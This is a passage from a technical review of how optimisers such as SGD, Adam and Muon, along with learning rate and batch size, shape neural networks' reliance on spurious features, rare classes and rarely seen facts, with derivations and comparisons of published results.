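where $\alpha_t$ is Adam's learning rate. With $\beta_1=\mu$, Adam's running average $m_t$ is $(1-\mu)$ times the running sum $b_t$ that momentum uses. Setting

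$$\alpha_t = \eta\,\epsilon\,\frac{1-\mu^t}{1-\mu}$$

cancels the other constants, and as $\epsilon$ grows the step approaches momentum's own step, $-\eta\,b_t$.

The change is gradual and depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose two weights have steady gradients, and the first weight's gradient is ten times as large as the second's. The table shows how many times further Adam moves the first weight than the second.

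| $\epsilon$ | Gradients 0.01 and 0.001 | Gradients 0.0001 and 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 (default) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that momentum is a special case of Adam, so Adam can never do worse than momentum if all its settings are tuned thoroughly enough. To test whether this matters in practice, they repeated Wilson and colleagues' experiment training a VGG network on CIFAR-10. Tuning only the learning rate reproduced the original result, with Adam and RMSProp doing worse than the others. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error.

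For Adam, that final search covered values of $\epsilon$ between one million and ten billion. With $\epsilon$ that large, Adam is effectively the same as momentum, so the tie is weak evidence about adaptive updates. In a more informative experiment, they kept $\epsilon$ at its earlier fixed value and tuned the initial learning rate and its schedule, and the differences in test error again disappeared. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) also found that the learning rate determines which optimiser performs better with VGG on CIFAR-10. The learning rate had a sensitivity score of 0.990, while the score for $\epsilon$ was about zero.

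Naganuma and colleagues accept the argument about special cases, so they kept $\epsilon$ between 0.00000001 and 0.001, a range they describe as wider than common practice but still adaptive. If the search had been free to turn Adam into momentum, the comparison could not have shown whether adapting the step to each weight helps or hurts. The restriction is necessary for studying what adaptive steps do to a network, but an unrestricted search is more useful to someone who is able to tune everything and wants the best result Adam can achieve.

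However, Adam may not be very adaptive in the upper part of that range. If the gradient of a network with 25 million weights has a length of 1, its typical entry is 0.0002, a fifth of the largest $\epsilon$ allowed. Naganuma and colleagues drew their initial settings from uniform distributions. If these were uniform in $\epsilon$ itself and not in its logarithm, about half of the first draws were above 0.0005. Many runs labelled Adam may then have behaved much like momentum, which would tend to shrink the measured differences. In a separate experiment, increasing $\epsilon$ brought Adam's accuracy on shifted data closer to momentum's, as expected if the adaptive steps were causing the deficit.

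Some of Adam's settings imitate momentum, so with unlimited tuning Adam would do at least as well as momentum on the measure that the search optimises. It might still do worse on shifted data, because a search for the highest in-distribution accuracy may choose an adaptive setting that is slightly more accurate in distribution but much less accurate after the shift.

### Opposite results on CivilComments

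The two studies conflict most directly on CivilComments. Naganuma and colleagues' best scores were 60.07% for Nesterov momentum, 57.69% for momentum, 51.66% for plain SGD, 46.82% for Adam and 45.39% for RMSProp, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam 26 points ahead of SGD.

Both studies report worst-group accuracy, but almost everything else differs:

| | Naganuma and colleagues | Vasudeva and colleagues |
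|---|---|---|
| Network | DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | BERT |
| Search | 543 to 594 runs per optimiser | 4 combinations of settings per optimiser |
| SGD's learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Adam's learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.00001 or 0.00002 |
| Momentum in the best SGD result | Yes, Nesterov | No |
| Batch size | 16 | 32 |
| Choice of model | Best on test data | Best worst group on validation data |
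| Score reported | Best run | Average of four runs |

Momentum accounts for part of the conflict. Without it, Naganuma and colleagues' SGD leads Adam by 4.8 points instead of 13.25 and scores about 8 points higher than SGD in the other study. Adam's scores differ by almost 23 points between the two studies, so it is more important to explain why Adam did so much worse with DistilBERT than with BERT.

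The learning rate is a likely reason. Vasudeva and colleagues used 0.00001 for Adam, which is the bottom of the other study's range. If that study's initial draws were uniform on an ordinary scale, only about one in a thousand would have been at or below 0.00002. The Bayesian search could later have moved towards such low rates, but it would probably not have done so if higher ones gave similar in-distribution accuracy. Choi and colleagues warn against sharing one range across optimisers, because a learning rate means something different in each update rule. They searched on a logarithmic scale.

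SGD may have had the reverse problem in the later study, where its steps were probably too short. Each study may therefore have used unsuitable settings for the optimiser that did worse.

Naganuma and colleagues also tested DistilBERT with eight schedules for changing the learning rate during training, and momentum was more accurate than Adam under every one, by between 3 and 12 points. The schedule affected momentum more, with accuracy ranging from 47.54% to 57.69%, compared with 44.04% to 46.82% for Adam.

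The method of selecting models explains less of the difference between the studies. Oracle selection raises the scores in the earlier study, but non-adaptive methods lead by even more when models are selected using held-out data. The studies may also divide comments into groups differently, which could change all the scores, since the worst of many small groups usually scores lower than the worst of a few large ones. But that alone is unlikely to turn a 26-point lead for Adam into a 13-point lead for Nesterov momentum.

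Each result has a different weakness as evidence about spurious features. In Naganuma and colleagues' experiment, adaptive and non-adaptive methods reached similar in-distribution accuracy, so their worst-group gap is better evidence of reliance on demographic mentions than the gap in the later experiment, where SGD was also well behind Adam in overall accuracy. But Adam's worst-group score in the later experiment is higher than the best of all 2,854 runs in the earlier one, even though Naganuma and colleagues used test data to choose that run. Unless differences in the network or the groups explain this, the earlier search must have missed good settings for Adam. Naganuma and colleagues checked that their Adam results were at least as good as published ones, but the comparison they show covers only DomainBed.

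A direct test would train each of DistilBERT and BERT separately with momentum and with Adam, using the same groups, the same selection rule and learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If momentum still did better with DistilBERT and Adam with BERT, the difference between the networks would explain the conflict. If the same optimiser did better with both, the disagreement probably came from the settings.

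## Learning rate and batch size

A network's reliance on a spurious feature can change substantially with the learning rate and batch size, even if the update rule stays the same. In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained with SGD relied less on spurious features when the learning rate was larger and the batches were smaller. Full-batch gradient descent gave no such benefit and sometimes increased the reliance. Mirzaie and colleagues describe the effect as apparently unique to SGD, but they contrast SGD with full-batch gradient descent, not with Adam or Muon.

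### The penalty hidden in a finite step

Their explanation starts from the fact that SGD, unlike gradient flow, takes steps of finite length. Suppose a training set consists of two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The first step moves the weights by $-\eta g_1$, so by the second step the other batch's gradient is about $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$. After both steps,

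$$w = w_0-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1$$

If the order of the batches is random, the last term averages $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}(H_2g_1+H_1g_2)$. Gradient flow on the whole training set, run for the same time, has instead

$$\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}(H_1+H_2)(g_1+g_2)$$

which contains two extra terms, $H_1g_1$ and $H_2g_2$. SGD lacks them because no batch follows itself within a pass. Since $2H_kg_k$ is the gradient of $\|g_k\|^2$, SGD moves as if it were following gradient flow on a loss with an added penalty. For $m$ batches and an original loss $C$, this modified loss is

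$$C_{\text{SGD}} = C+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^m\|g_k\|^2$$

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the average path of SGD stays close to gradient flow on the training loss plus a penalty if the learning rate is small but finite. They also found that adding the penalty explicitly can raise test accuracy when the learning rate is small.

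The penalty has two parts, because the average of the squared batch gradients equals the squared full gradient plus a variance:

$$\frac1m\sum_k\|g_k\|^2 = \|\nabla C\|^2+\frac1m\sum_k\|g_k-\nabla C\|^2$$

Full-batch gradient descent has only the first part of the penalty. The second part measures how much the gradient varies between batches, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/b$, where $b$ is the batch size. The penalty from batch noise is therefore roughly proportional to $\eta/b$.

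### Why batch noise can count against a shortcut

Mirzaie and colleagues analyse this penalty in linear models. According to *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, a third-party summary by Papernotes, their main example is the four-point model. This model is Puli and colleagues' data without the noise inputs. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020) had already used a similar dataset to study reliance on spurious features.

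Each input is $x=(y,Bz)$, where the spurious feature $z$ differs from the label $y$ in a share $\rho$ of the examples. With weights $w_y$ and $w_z$, an ordinary example has the score $w_y+Bw_z$, and an exception has $w_y-Bw_z$. Write $u=Bw_z$ for the spurious feature's contribution. If the loss on an example is $e^{-\text{score}}$, then for any fixed $w_y$ the average loss is lowest at

$$u=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

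For $\rho=0.1$ this is about 1.10. The classifier uses the spurious feature because it raises the scores of the nine in ten examples where the feature agrees with the label.

Batches disagree because they contain different shares of exceptions, $\rho_k$. The variance part of the penalty works out as

$$\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho_k)\,e^{-2w_y}\left[(e^u-e^{-u})^2+B^2(e^u+e^{-u})^2\right]$$

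This penalty is smallest at $u=0$, where the classifier ignores the spurious feature. For large $B$, it is about 2.8 times as large at $u=1.10$. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has small gradients on ordinary examples and large, opposing ones on exceptions, so its batch gradient depends heavily on how many exceptions the batch contains. The penalty also falls as $w_y$ grows, which favours the core feature.

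This push is modest in a simple case. With $B=3$, $\eta=0.1$ and $w_y=0$, batches of 8 lower the best $u$ from 1.10 to about 1.04, and batches of 256 barely change it. The push also fades during training, because the penalty shrinks as $e^{-2w_y}$ while the loss shrinks only as $e^{-w_y}$. If this mechanism matters in real networks, it should matter most while the gradients are still large.

For fixed $w_y$, the full-batch part of the penalty is lowest at the same $u$ as the loss, so it pushes neither way. According to Papernotes, Mirzaie and colleagues prove a less favourable result for gradient descent when both weights can change. For $\rho<\tfrac13$ and large enough $B$ and training sets, a finite step raises $w_z$ by at least an amount proportional to $\eta\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. For SGD, the change in $w_z$ is at most

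$$\eta\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}\left(C_1-C_2\frac{B}{b}\right)$$

plus smaller terms, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Small batches make the bracket negative, and SGD then relies less on the spurious feature than gradient flow does.

A corollary guarantees this if the batch size $b$ is below a limit of order $B/(\rho(1-\rho))$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The limit rises when $B$ is larger or exceptions to the spurious correlation are rarer, so the formula implies that stronger spurious correlations allow larger batches. Papernotes concludes the opposite, that they need smaller ones.

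### Worst-group accuracy at different batch sizes

Papernotes also reports the main experiments. In the table, exceptions make up 5% of the training data, and each entry is the highest worst-group accuracy across six learning rates.

| Dataset | $b=8$ | $b=16$ | $b=32$ | $b=64$ | $b=128$ | $b=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| Dominoes | 59.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
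| Waterbirds | 79.7% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 51.9% | 45.3% | 40.5% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 77.9% |

Scores fall clearly between the smallest and largest batches, by 16 points on Dominoes and 11.5 points on Waterbirds. The evidence from CelebA is less convincing, because scores for batches of 8 and 256 are within a point of each other and worst-group scores on this dataset have a large sampling error.

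The best scores differ across batch sizes. If only the ratio $\eta/b$ mattered, they would be about equal, because a higher learning rate would compensate for a larger batch. According to the theory, one reason for the difference is that raising $\eta$ and $b$ together leaves the noise penalty unchanged but strengthens the full-batch penalty. High learning rates can also make training unstable. Papernotes reports that worst-group accuracy rose with the learning rate up to a point and then fell.

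The researchers also trained transformers on text at a fixed learning rate. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.72% with batches of 8 to 53.70% with batches of 128, while average accuracy stayed near 92%, which suggests that the networks relied more on the spurious feature rather than becoming less accurate in general. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.6 points between batches of 8 and 256, and average accuracy fell by 2.8. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass through the data, so the MultiNLI networks may simply have trained less. *The Silent Helper* reports a similar trend over various datasets and argues that better overall generalisation does not explain the gain in worst-group accuracy.

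The CivilComments result is relevant to the conflicting findings of Naganuma and colleagues, who used batches of 16, and Vasudeva and colleagues, who used 32. In Papernotes' figures, doubling the batch size from 16 to 32 alone lowers worst-group accuracy by almost 5 points. This could explain part of the difference in SGD's scores, but not the much larger difference in Adam's.

Small batches may help only when training revisits the same examples. *Beyond Implicit Bias* found no advantage from small batches in online learning, where every batch is new. A possible reason, based on the two-batch calculation, is that the average of $H_2g_1$ over independent new batches is the product of the full-data Hessian and gradient, so over two steps only the full-batch penalty appears at this order.

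Noise doesn't remove every shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses small-batch online SGD on a task with a linear spurious feature and a quadratic core one. It proves that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the core feature. In its experiments, the network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one, and separate groups of neurons represented the two.

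Learning rate and batch size may also affect reliance on spurious correlations through memorisation. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, showed that small-batch SGD shrinks first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs towards zero, again with a strength proportional to $\eta/b$. Full-batch gradient descent needed an explicit penalty to do so. Puli and colleagues argue that a classifier that follows a shortcut uses irrelevant noise inputs to fit the exceptions. Shrinking the weights on those inputs should make the shortcut solution harder to maintain, although Beneventano and colleagues did not test spurious features.

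### Large learning rates across datasets and optimisers

The broadest evidence on learning rates comes from an earlier study, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, in which Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on artificial and natural datasets. Most runs used SGD with a constant learning rate and batches of 100, and continued until the network classified every training example correctly. This removes the simplest objection to such comparisons, that networks with low learning rates had too little time to fit the data.

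In the test sets, the spurious feature was no longer linked to the label. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates tried, with each accuracy averaged over at least three runs. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. Double MNIST pairs a dim core digit with a bright spurious one, and MNIST-CIFAR is a ten-class version of Dominoes.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
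|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

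The learning rate mattered far more for the ResNets than for the fully connected networks. This makes Vasudeva and colleagues' SGD scores on Dominoes look even less reliable, because their ResNet-18 used a rate of 0.001, the lowest in the range here.

Higher learning rates also made networks easier to compress. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of a network's neurons or filters and measured how much of its accuracy it retained. For ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, the average share of accuracy retained ranged from 25% to 77% across learning rates.

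Batch size and momentum had effects of similar size. On Colored MNIST, ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% across batch sizes, and from 68.4% to 91.2% across momentum values between 0.1 and 0.99. Both results fit the penalty theory, because smaller batches add noise and a momentum of 0.99 makes steps up to 100 times as long.

Barsbey and colleagues propose a different mechanism. Networks tend to learn the spurious feature first, and large steps then make their scores grow quickly, so they become confidently wrong about the exceptions, where that feature points to the wrong class. Cross-entropy gives confident errors a large loss and confident correct answers almost none. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, and a two-class network gives every ordinary example a score of $k$ and every exception $-k$. The exceptions supply about 7% of the total slope of the loss at $k=1$,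 but 79% at $k=5$. At high confidence they dominate the gradient as if they had been given extra weight, and the resulting updates can break the network's reliance on the spurious feature.

In support of this, test accuracy correlated strongly with the highest share of the batch loss that the exceptions reached during training. A large learning rate could raise both, though, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause. Another experiment on CIFAR-10 started with a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001. Lowering the rate by step 1,000, or after two passes through the data, still gave nearly all the benefit. Both mechanisms predict an early effect, because both depend on large gradients.

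Training on Colored MNIST at a low learning rate with an explicit gradient penalty, which Smith and colleagues used on other tasks, could help separate the two explanations. If robustness rose without a phase of confident errors, the penalty would be the better explanation.

The learning rate also has an effect with optimisers other than SGD. Barsbey and colleagues found the same trend with Adam on Colored MNIST. With AdamW, a pretrained vision transformer's worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% for rates between 0.0000001 and 0.0001. With PSGD, an optimiser that rescales the gradient using an estimate of the loss's curvature, ResNet-50's accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 24.2% to 93.1%. Few published gaps between optimisers are as large as that range.

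### How noise brings back the strongest-first order in Muon

Batch noise affects Muon in another way. In the linear theory, full-batch spectral descent learns strong and weak features at the same rate because it discards the size of the gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise makes learning depend on gradient size again, and the mechanism can be seen with a single weight.

Suppose the true slope in that weight is $a$, a batch gives the slope $a+\xi$, and the optimiser uses only the sign. Each step still has length 1, but noise sometimes reverses its direction. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the average step is

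$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(a+\xi)] = 2F(a)-1 \approx 2f(0)\,a$$

where $F(a)$ is the probability that the noise is below $a$, and $f(0)$ is its density at zero. The approximation holds when $a$ is small compared with the noise. The average step is then proportional to the slope, as in SGD.

Suppose a strong feature has a slope of 4, a weak one has a slope of 1, and the slope on a single example varies with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging over a batch divides this standard deviation by the square root of the batch size. If the noise is normally distributed, the average steps are as follows.

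| Batch size | Noise | Average step, strong feature | Average step, weak feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

With a batch size of one, the weak feature's weight moves in the right direction on only 52% of steps, and the strong feature's weight does so on 58%. Most of these movements cancel out, and the net movement reflects the original four-to-one ratio between the strong and weak features.

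Muon does the same with directions instead of single weights. Every orthogonalised batch gradient has equal singular values, but a weak feature's contribution changes sign between batches more often than a strong one's, so more of it cancels over many steps. Momentum reduces this effect because it averages gradients before Muon orthogonalises them. If the noise is independent between batches, a momentum of 0.95 reduces its variance as much as a 39-fold larger batch would. Jacobs and Burkholz report that small batches restored the order even with momentum.

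For the two-layer linear network, they derive the equation for strong noise, with time rescaled:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\sqrt a\,(s-a)$$

Here $a$ is again a feature's learned strength and $s$ its target. If the targets are 4 and 1 and both strengths start at 0.001, the network has learned 19% of the weak feature by the time it has learned half of the strong one, compared with 0.8% under gradient flow and 100% under full-batch spectral descent. Noise therefore restores the order in which gradient flow learns the features, but not the long wait between them. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge this and suggest that their noise model, which treats all directions alike, may be responsible. Adding layers brings the equation closer to gradient flow.

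Gradient noise can also change the final solution. In a 20-layer diagonal network whose target depended on only a few inputs, full-batch sign descent fitted the training data with a solution spread over many inputs and generalised poorly. Training with small batches recovered the correct inputs, as did adding noise to the full gradient.

The evidence from large networks is less direct, because neither of the two experiments below included a known spurious feature. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with Muon and measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a matrix uses. Smaller batches gave lower ranks at every learning rate they tested. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, though this increase was larger than the variation between runs.

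The batch size below which the order returns is also not fixed, because the effect depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks with Muon using batches of 64, and the networks still began using the spurious pixel early.

### When smaller batches help one optimiser and hurt another

In the SGD theory, noise acts against features that the exceptions contradict, whereas in the Muon theory it favours strong features, whether core or spurious. The table combines both theories' predictions for smaller batches.

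| Training data | Predicted effect with SGD | Predicted effect with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature stronger, spurious feature has exceptions | Less reliance on the spurious feature | Core feature learned earlier, so less early reliance |
| Spurious feature stronger, with exceptions | Less reliance on the spurious feature | Spurious feature learned earlier, so more early reliance |
| Spurious feature always matches the label | No penalty from exceptions | Whichever feature is stronger learned earlier |

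The effects agree in the first row and conflict in the second. The third row describes the original pixel experiment. No batch there contains any exceptions, so their share doesn't vary between batches, and the four-point argument does not predict that SGD will avoid the spurious feature.

The theory predicts the order in which Muon learns features, so its predictions matter most if training stops early or if learning one feature leaves little error for the other to reduce. Muon's finite steps may also have a regularising effect, which the theory does not include.

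The second row implies that the better optimiser could depend on the batch size. With a strong spurious feature and large batches, Muon could do better because it learns the weaker core feature sooner. Smaller batches should then improve SGD's results and reduce Muon's advantage, and might reverse the ranking. A comparison at one learning rate and one batch size therefore doesn't show which optimiser is better in general. This applies to the group benchmarks, where Vasudeva and colleagues took SGD's learning rates for the photographs from earlier work. A stronger test would train with each optimiser at several batch sizes, retune the learning rate for each, and report worst-group accuracy at every setting.

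## Muon on rare classes, corrupted inputs and unseen combinations

Much of the evidence in Muon's favour comes from large batches. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues used batches of 512 to 2,048 for most of their image and text classifiers, because earlier studies had found that adaptive methods gain most over SGD with large batches. Their results may therefore overstate Muon's lead over SGD at smaller batch sizes.

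### Rare classes

In their linear model, each class has its own direction in the input. The strength of that direction grows with the class's share of the data, so a rare class is a weak feature.

One simulation has three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. When gradient flow has learned 77% of the final weight for the most common class, it has learned 53% for the rarest. When spectral descent reaches the same 77%, it has already finished learning the rarest class. With a greater imbalance, gradient flow would leave the rarest class further behind.

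The researchers then tested this on photographs. They made half the classes in CIFAR-10 rare by keeping only 250 training images of each, and 5,000 of each of the others, and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. After one pass through the data, the network trained with Muon was about 20% accurate on the rare classes, while the networks trained with Signum and normalised momentum descent (SGD with momentum but a fixed step length) were both below 10%. When all the classes were equally large, the optimisers performed similarly.

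Muon's lead on the rare classes was largest early in training, as the linear theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, the degree of imbalance affected this lead less, so part of it may come from faster training in general.

The ranking changed when training started from ImageNet weights, with Adam doing best on the rare classes of CIFAR-10, followed by Muon and Signum. There is therefore less reason to choose Muon for fine-tuning a pretrained network on unbalanced data than for training one from random weights.

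### Muon on data with spurious features

A rare class differs from the minority group in a dataset such as Waterbirds. The features of a rare class are weak, but they point to the right label. In a minority group, a strong feature points to the wrong label and the network has to rely on a weaker one instead, so learning the weak feature faster might not be enough to classify the group correctly.

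Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues tested this directly on four datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour matched the label in 99% of training images. All the optimisers soon classified test images almost perfectly when colour and label agreed. When they disagreed, accuracy improved much earlier with Muon than with Signum or normalised momentum descent.

The advantage on Colored MNIST did not extend to every optimiser related to spectral descent. Shampoo, an older method that becomes spectral descent if its running averages are switched off, did about as well as Adam.

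On the other three datasets, the researchers compared Muon with ordinary SGD and Adam. They show the results as curves, so the rankings are clearer than the sizes of the gaps.

| Dataset | Network | Batch size | Muon against SGD, worst group | Muon against Adam, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | ResNet-34, random weights | 2,048 | Better throughout | Better early, similar at the end |
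| MultiNLI | BERT, pretrained | 512 | Better | Slightly worse |
| CelebA | ResNet-50, pretrained | 1,024 | Better | Similar after longer fine-tuning |

On Dominoes, Muon had much higher decoded accuracy than SGD, so its network had learned more about the vehicles and also used them more. On MultiNLI and CelebA, average accuracy was similar for all the optimisers, so a generally worse classifier can't explain SGD's lower worst-group accuracy. The search over settings was wider than in the earlier comparison of SGD with Adam on these two datasets.

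These results support Muon over SGD more than they support Muon over Adam. They also come from datasets where the spurious feature tends to be dominant, according to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues. The linear theory favours spectral methods in that case, but the ranking was reversed when the spurious feature was a faint pixel.

Muon in these experiments also only roughly approximated spectral descent, because it used one Newton-Schulz iteration per step instead of the usual five. With Jordan's coefficients, one iteration reduces a 10:1 ratio between singular values to about 2:1, and a 100:1 ratio to about 20:1. Muon therefore narrowed the differences between strong and weak features without removing them. Five iterations might have increased its lead over SGD, or made it fit more noise.

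When group labels are available, weighting the loss is a stronger remedy than using Muon, though Muon has the advantage of not needing those labels. On Colored MNIST, normalised momentum descent with a weighted loss balanced the learning of colour and shape more than Muon did with an ordinary loss.

### Rarely seen facts in language models

Language models learn from text in which a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, argue that Muon suits this kind of data because of how a weight matrix can store facts. Suppose the vector $e_{s}$ represents "the United Nations headquarters is located in" and $e_{o}$ represents "New York City". A matrix that stores $K$ such facts can have the form

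$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{o_k}e_{s_k}^\top$$

If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular and have unit length, multiplying $W$ by $e_{s_k}$ returns $e_{o_k}$. Each fact then has its own singular direction. When training starts from zero, the gradient's singular value in that direction is roughly the fact's frequency in the training data. SGD therefore takes larger steps towards common facts, while spectral descent takes equal steps towards all of them.

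The difference can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 facts, and 200 of them make up 80% of the data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. A single gradient step that gives each common fact a probability of 99% gives each rare fact only about 0.2%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. According to the theorem in Wang and colleagues' paper, a spectral step that brings the best-learned fact to 99% also brings the worst-learned one close to 99%.

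Sign descent also learns all the facts equally if their vectors use different entries. If the entries overlap, as with features that share weights, the probability of the worst-learned fact can tend to zero as the number of facts grows.

To test the prediction, Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared in the training data very often and most appeared rarely. Whether trained with Muon, Adam or SGD with momentum, the model became almost perfect on the most frequent people. On the rare ones, it did poorly with SGD, better with Adam, and much better still with Muon.

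In another experiment, Wang and colleagues helped locate Muon's advantage by training models of the same size on web text, using Muon for some weight matrices and Adam for the rest. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key matrices determine which positions exchange information, and the value and output matrices determine what they exchange. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

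| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices have as many weights as the value and output matrices, so the number of weights can't explain the difference between 9% and 45%. Earlier research had found that transformers store facts in the value, output and feed-forward matrices. In the biography task, too, using Muon on these matrices gave most of the gain on rare people.

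Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained on 500 children's stories. Muon learned both rare and frequent tokens (words or parts of words) faster than SGD or Adam. The batches contained only 32 sequences, so Muon's advantage does not always need large batches. When they mixed 18,000 story samples with 2,000 arithmetic sequences, Muon did better than SGD on the rarer arithmetic, but only about as well as Adam.

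None of these tasks contains misleading information. Under the theory, Muon has no way to distinguish a factual error that appears in a few documents from a rare fact, because both are rare associations, so it may learn both more quickly.

### Corrupted images and texts

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained networks on clean data and tested them on corrupted inputs. For image classification, they trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet and tested them on 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, at five levels of severity. For language modelling, they tested two sizes of GPT-2 on text with inserted, missing, swapped and mistyped letters.

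Muon had the best average result for all four networks. On the vision transformer and both language models, it also did best on every type of corruption, but on ResNet-18, SGD was slightly ahead on blur and digital distortion. SGD did better than Adam on the ResNet and worse on the vision transformer, so the ranking of these two older optimisers depends on the architecture.

Ruan and colleagues gave every optimiser the same amount of training and tuned its learning rate separately, but they did not match the networks' accuracy on clean data. A network that classifies clean images better usually classifies corrupted ones better too, so some of Muon's advantage may come from better training overall.

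They also looked for the advantage inside the transformers by training a probe on each layer's output to predict the correct class. They then measured how far the probe's score for the correct class exceeded its highest score for a wrong one. At the last layer of the vision transformer, the average gap was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Muon had the largest gap at most layers of both the vision transformer and the smaller GPT-2.

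A larger gap means a corruption must change the scores more before the answer changes. But unlike the margin in the linear theory, this gap is not measured relative to the size of the weights. Doubling all the scores would double both the gap and the effect of a corruption, without changing any answers. Muon's 5% lead over Adam at the last layer is therefore weak evidence about robustness by itself, and the accuracy on damaged images is more direct evidence.

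A network can be robust to corruption and still rely on spurious features. Blurring a photograph of a waterbird on a lake leaves the lake visible, and the lake still indicates the right label. A network that relied on the background could do better on blurred images than one that relied on the bird, because a large area of water survives blurring better than the shape of a beak. To test reliance on the background, the experimenter has to change the relation between background and label, which these corruptions leave intact.

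#### Transfer to new tasks

The transfer experiments measure something closer to decoded accuracy. Ruan and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained a new last layer to classify satellite images, food, flowers or cars. The networks trained with Muon matched or beat the others in all eight combinations of network and task. The researchers also fine-tuned all the weights of the language models on three sets of instructions, always using Adam so that only the original training differed. The models first trained with Muon predicted the new texts better than those first trained with Adam.

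These networks apparently held more usable information than their original tasks required. Measurements of effective rank also suggest this. Averaged over the layers of the vision transformer, the effective rank of the representations was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. For the smaller GPT-2, it was 16.00 with Muon and 11.12 with Adam.

Ruan and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier whose classes form groups, such as breeds of dog within the group "dog". Each input contains a feature shared by the whole group and a feature specific to its class. If both features are equally strong and each group has nine classes, their formulas give the following ratio between how strongly the trained classifier separates groups and how strongly it separates classes within a group:

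- Muon: $\sqrt{1+9}\approx3.2$
- Adam: $1+9=10$

Adam's classifier therefore puts more weight than Muon's on telling dogs from other animals, relative to telling the breeds apart. Gradient descent also has a higher ratio than Muon until the loss becomes extremely small. At the same training loss, Muon's lower ratio gives it a larger average gap between the right and wrong classes and a higher effective rank.

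A representation with more directions can encode both the bird and the background. This makes retraining the last layer a more promising fix, but the original classifier could still rely on either feature.

### Unseen pairs of sources

Treating directions equally can also prevent a network from finding a rule that applies everywhere. Dragutinović and colleagues show this with a routing task they adapted from work by Saxe and colleagues.

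As an analogy, suppose a translation system learns to turn English number words into English and French, French ones into French and German, and German ones into German and English. It is never trained to turn English into German. If it converts every word into a common code for the number, it can still do this translation, because its English encoder and German decoder both use that code. If it instead learns a separate mapping for each pair of languages in its training data, it has no mapping from English to German.

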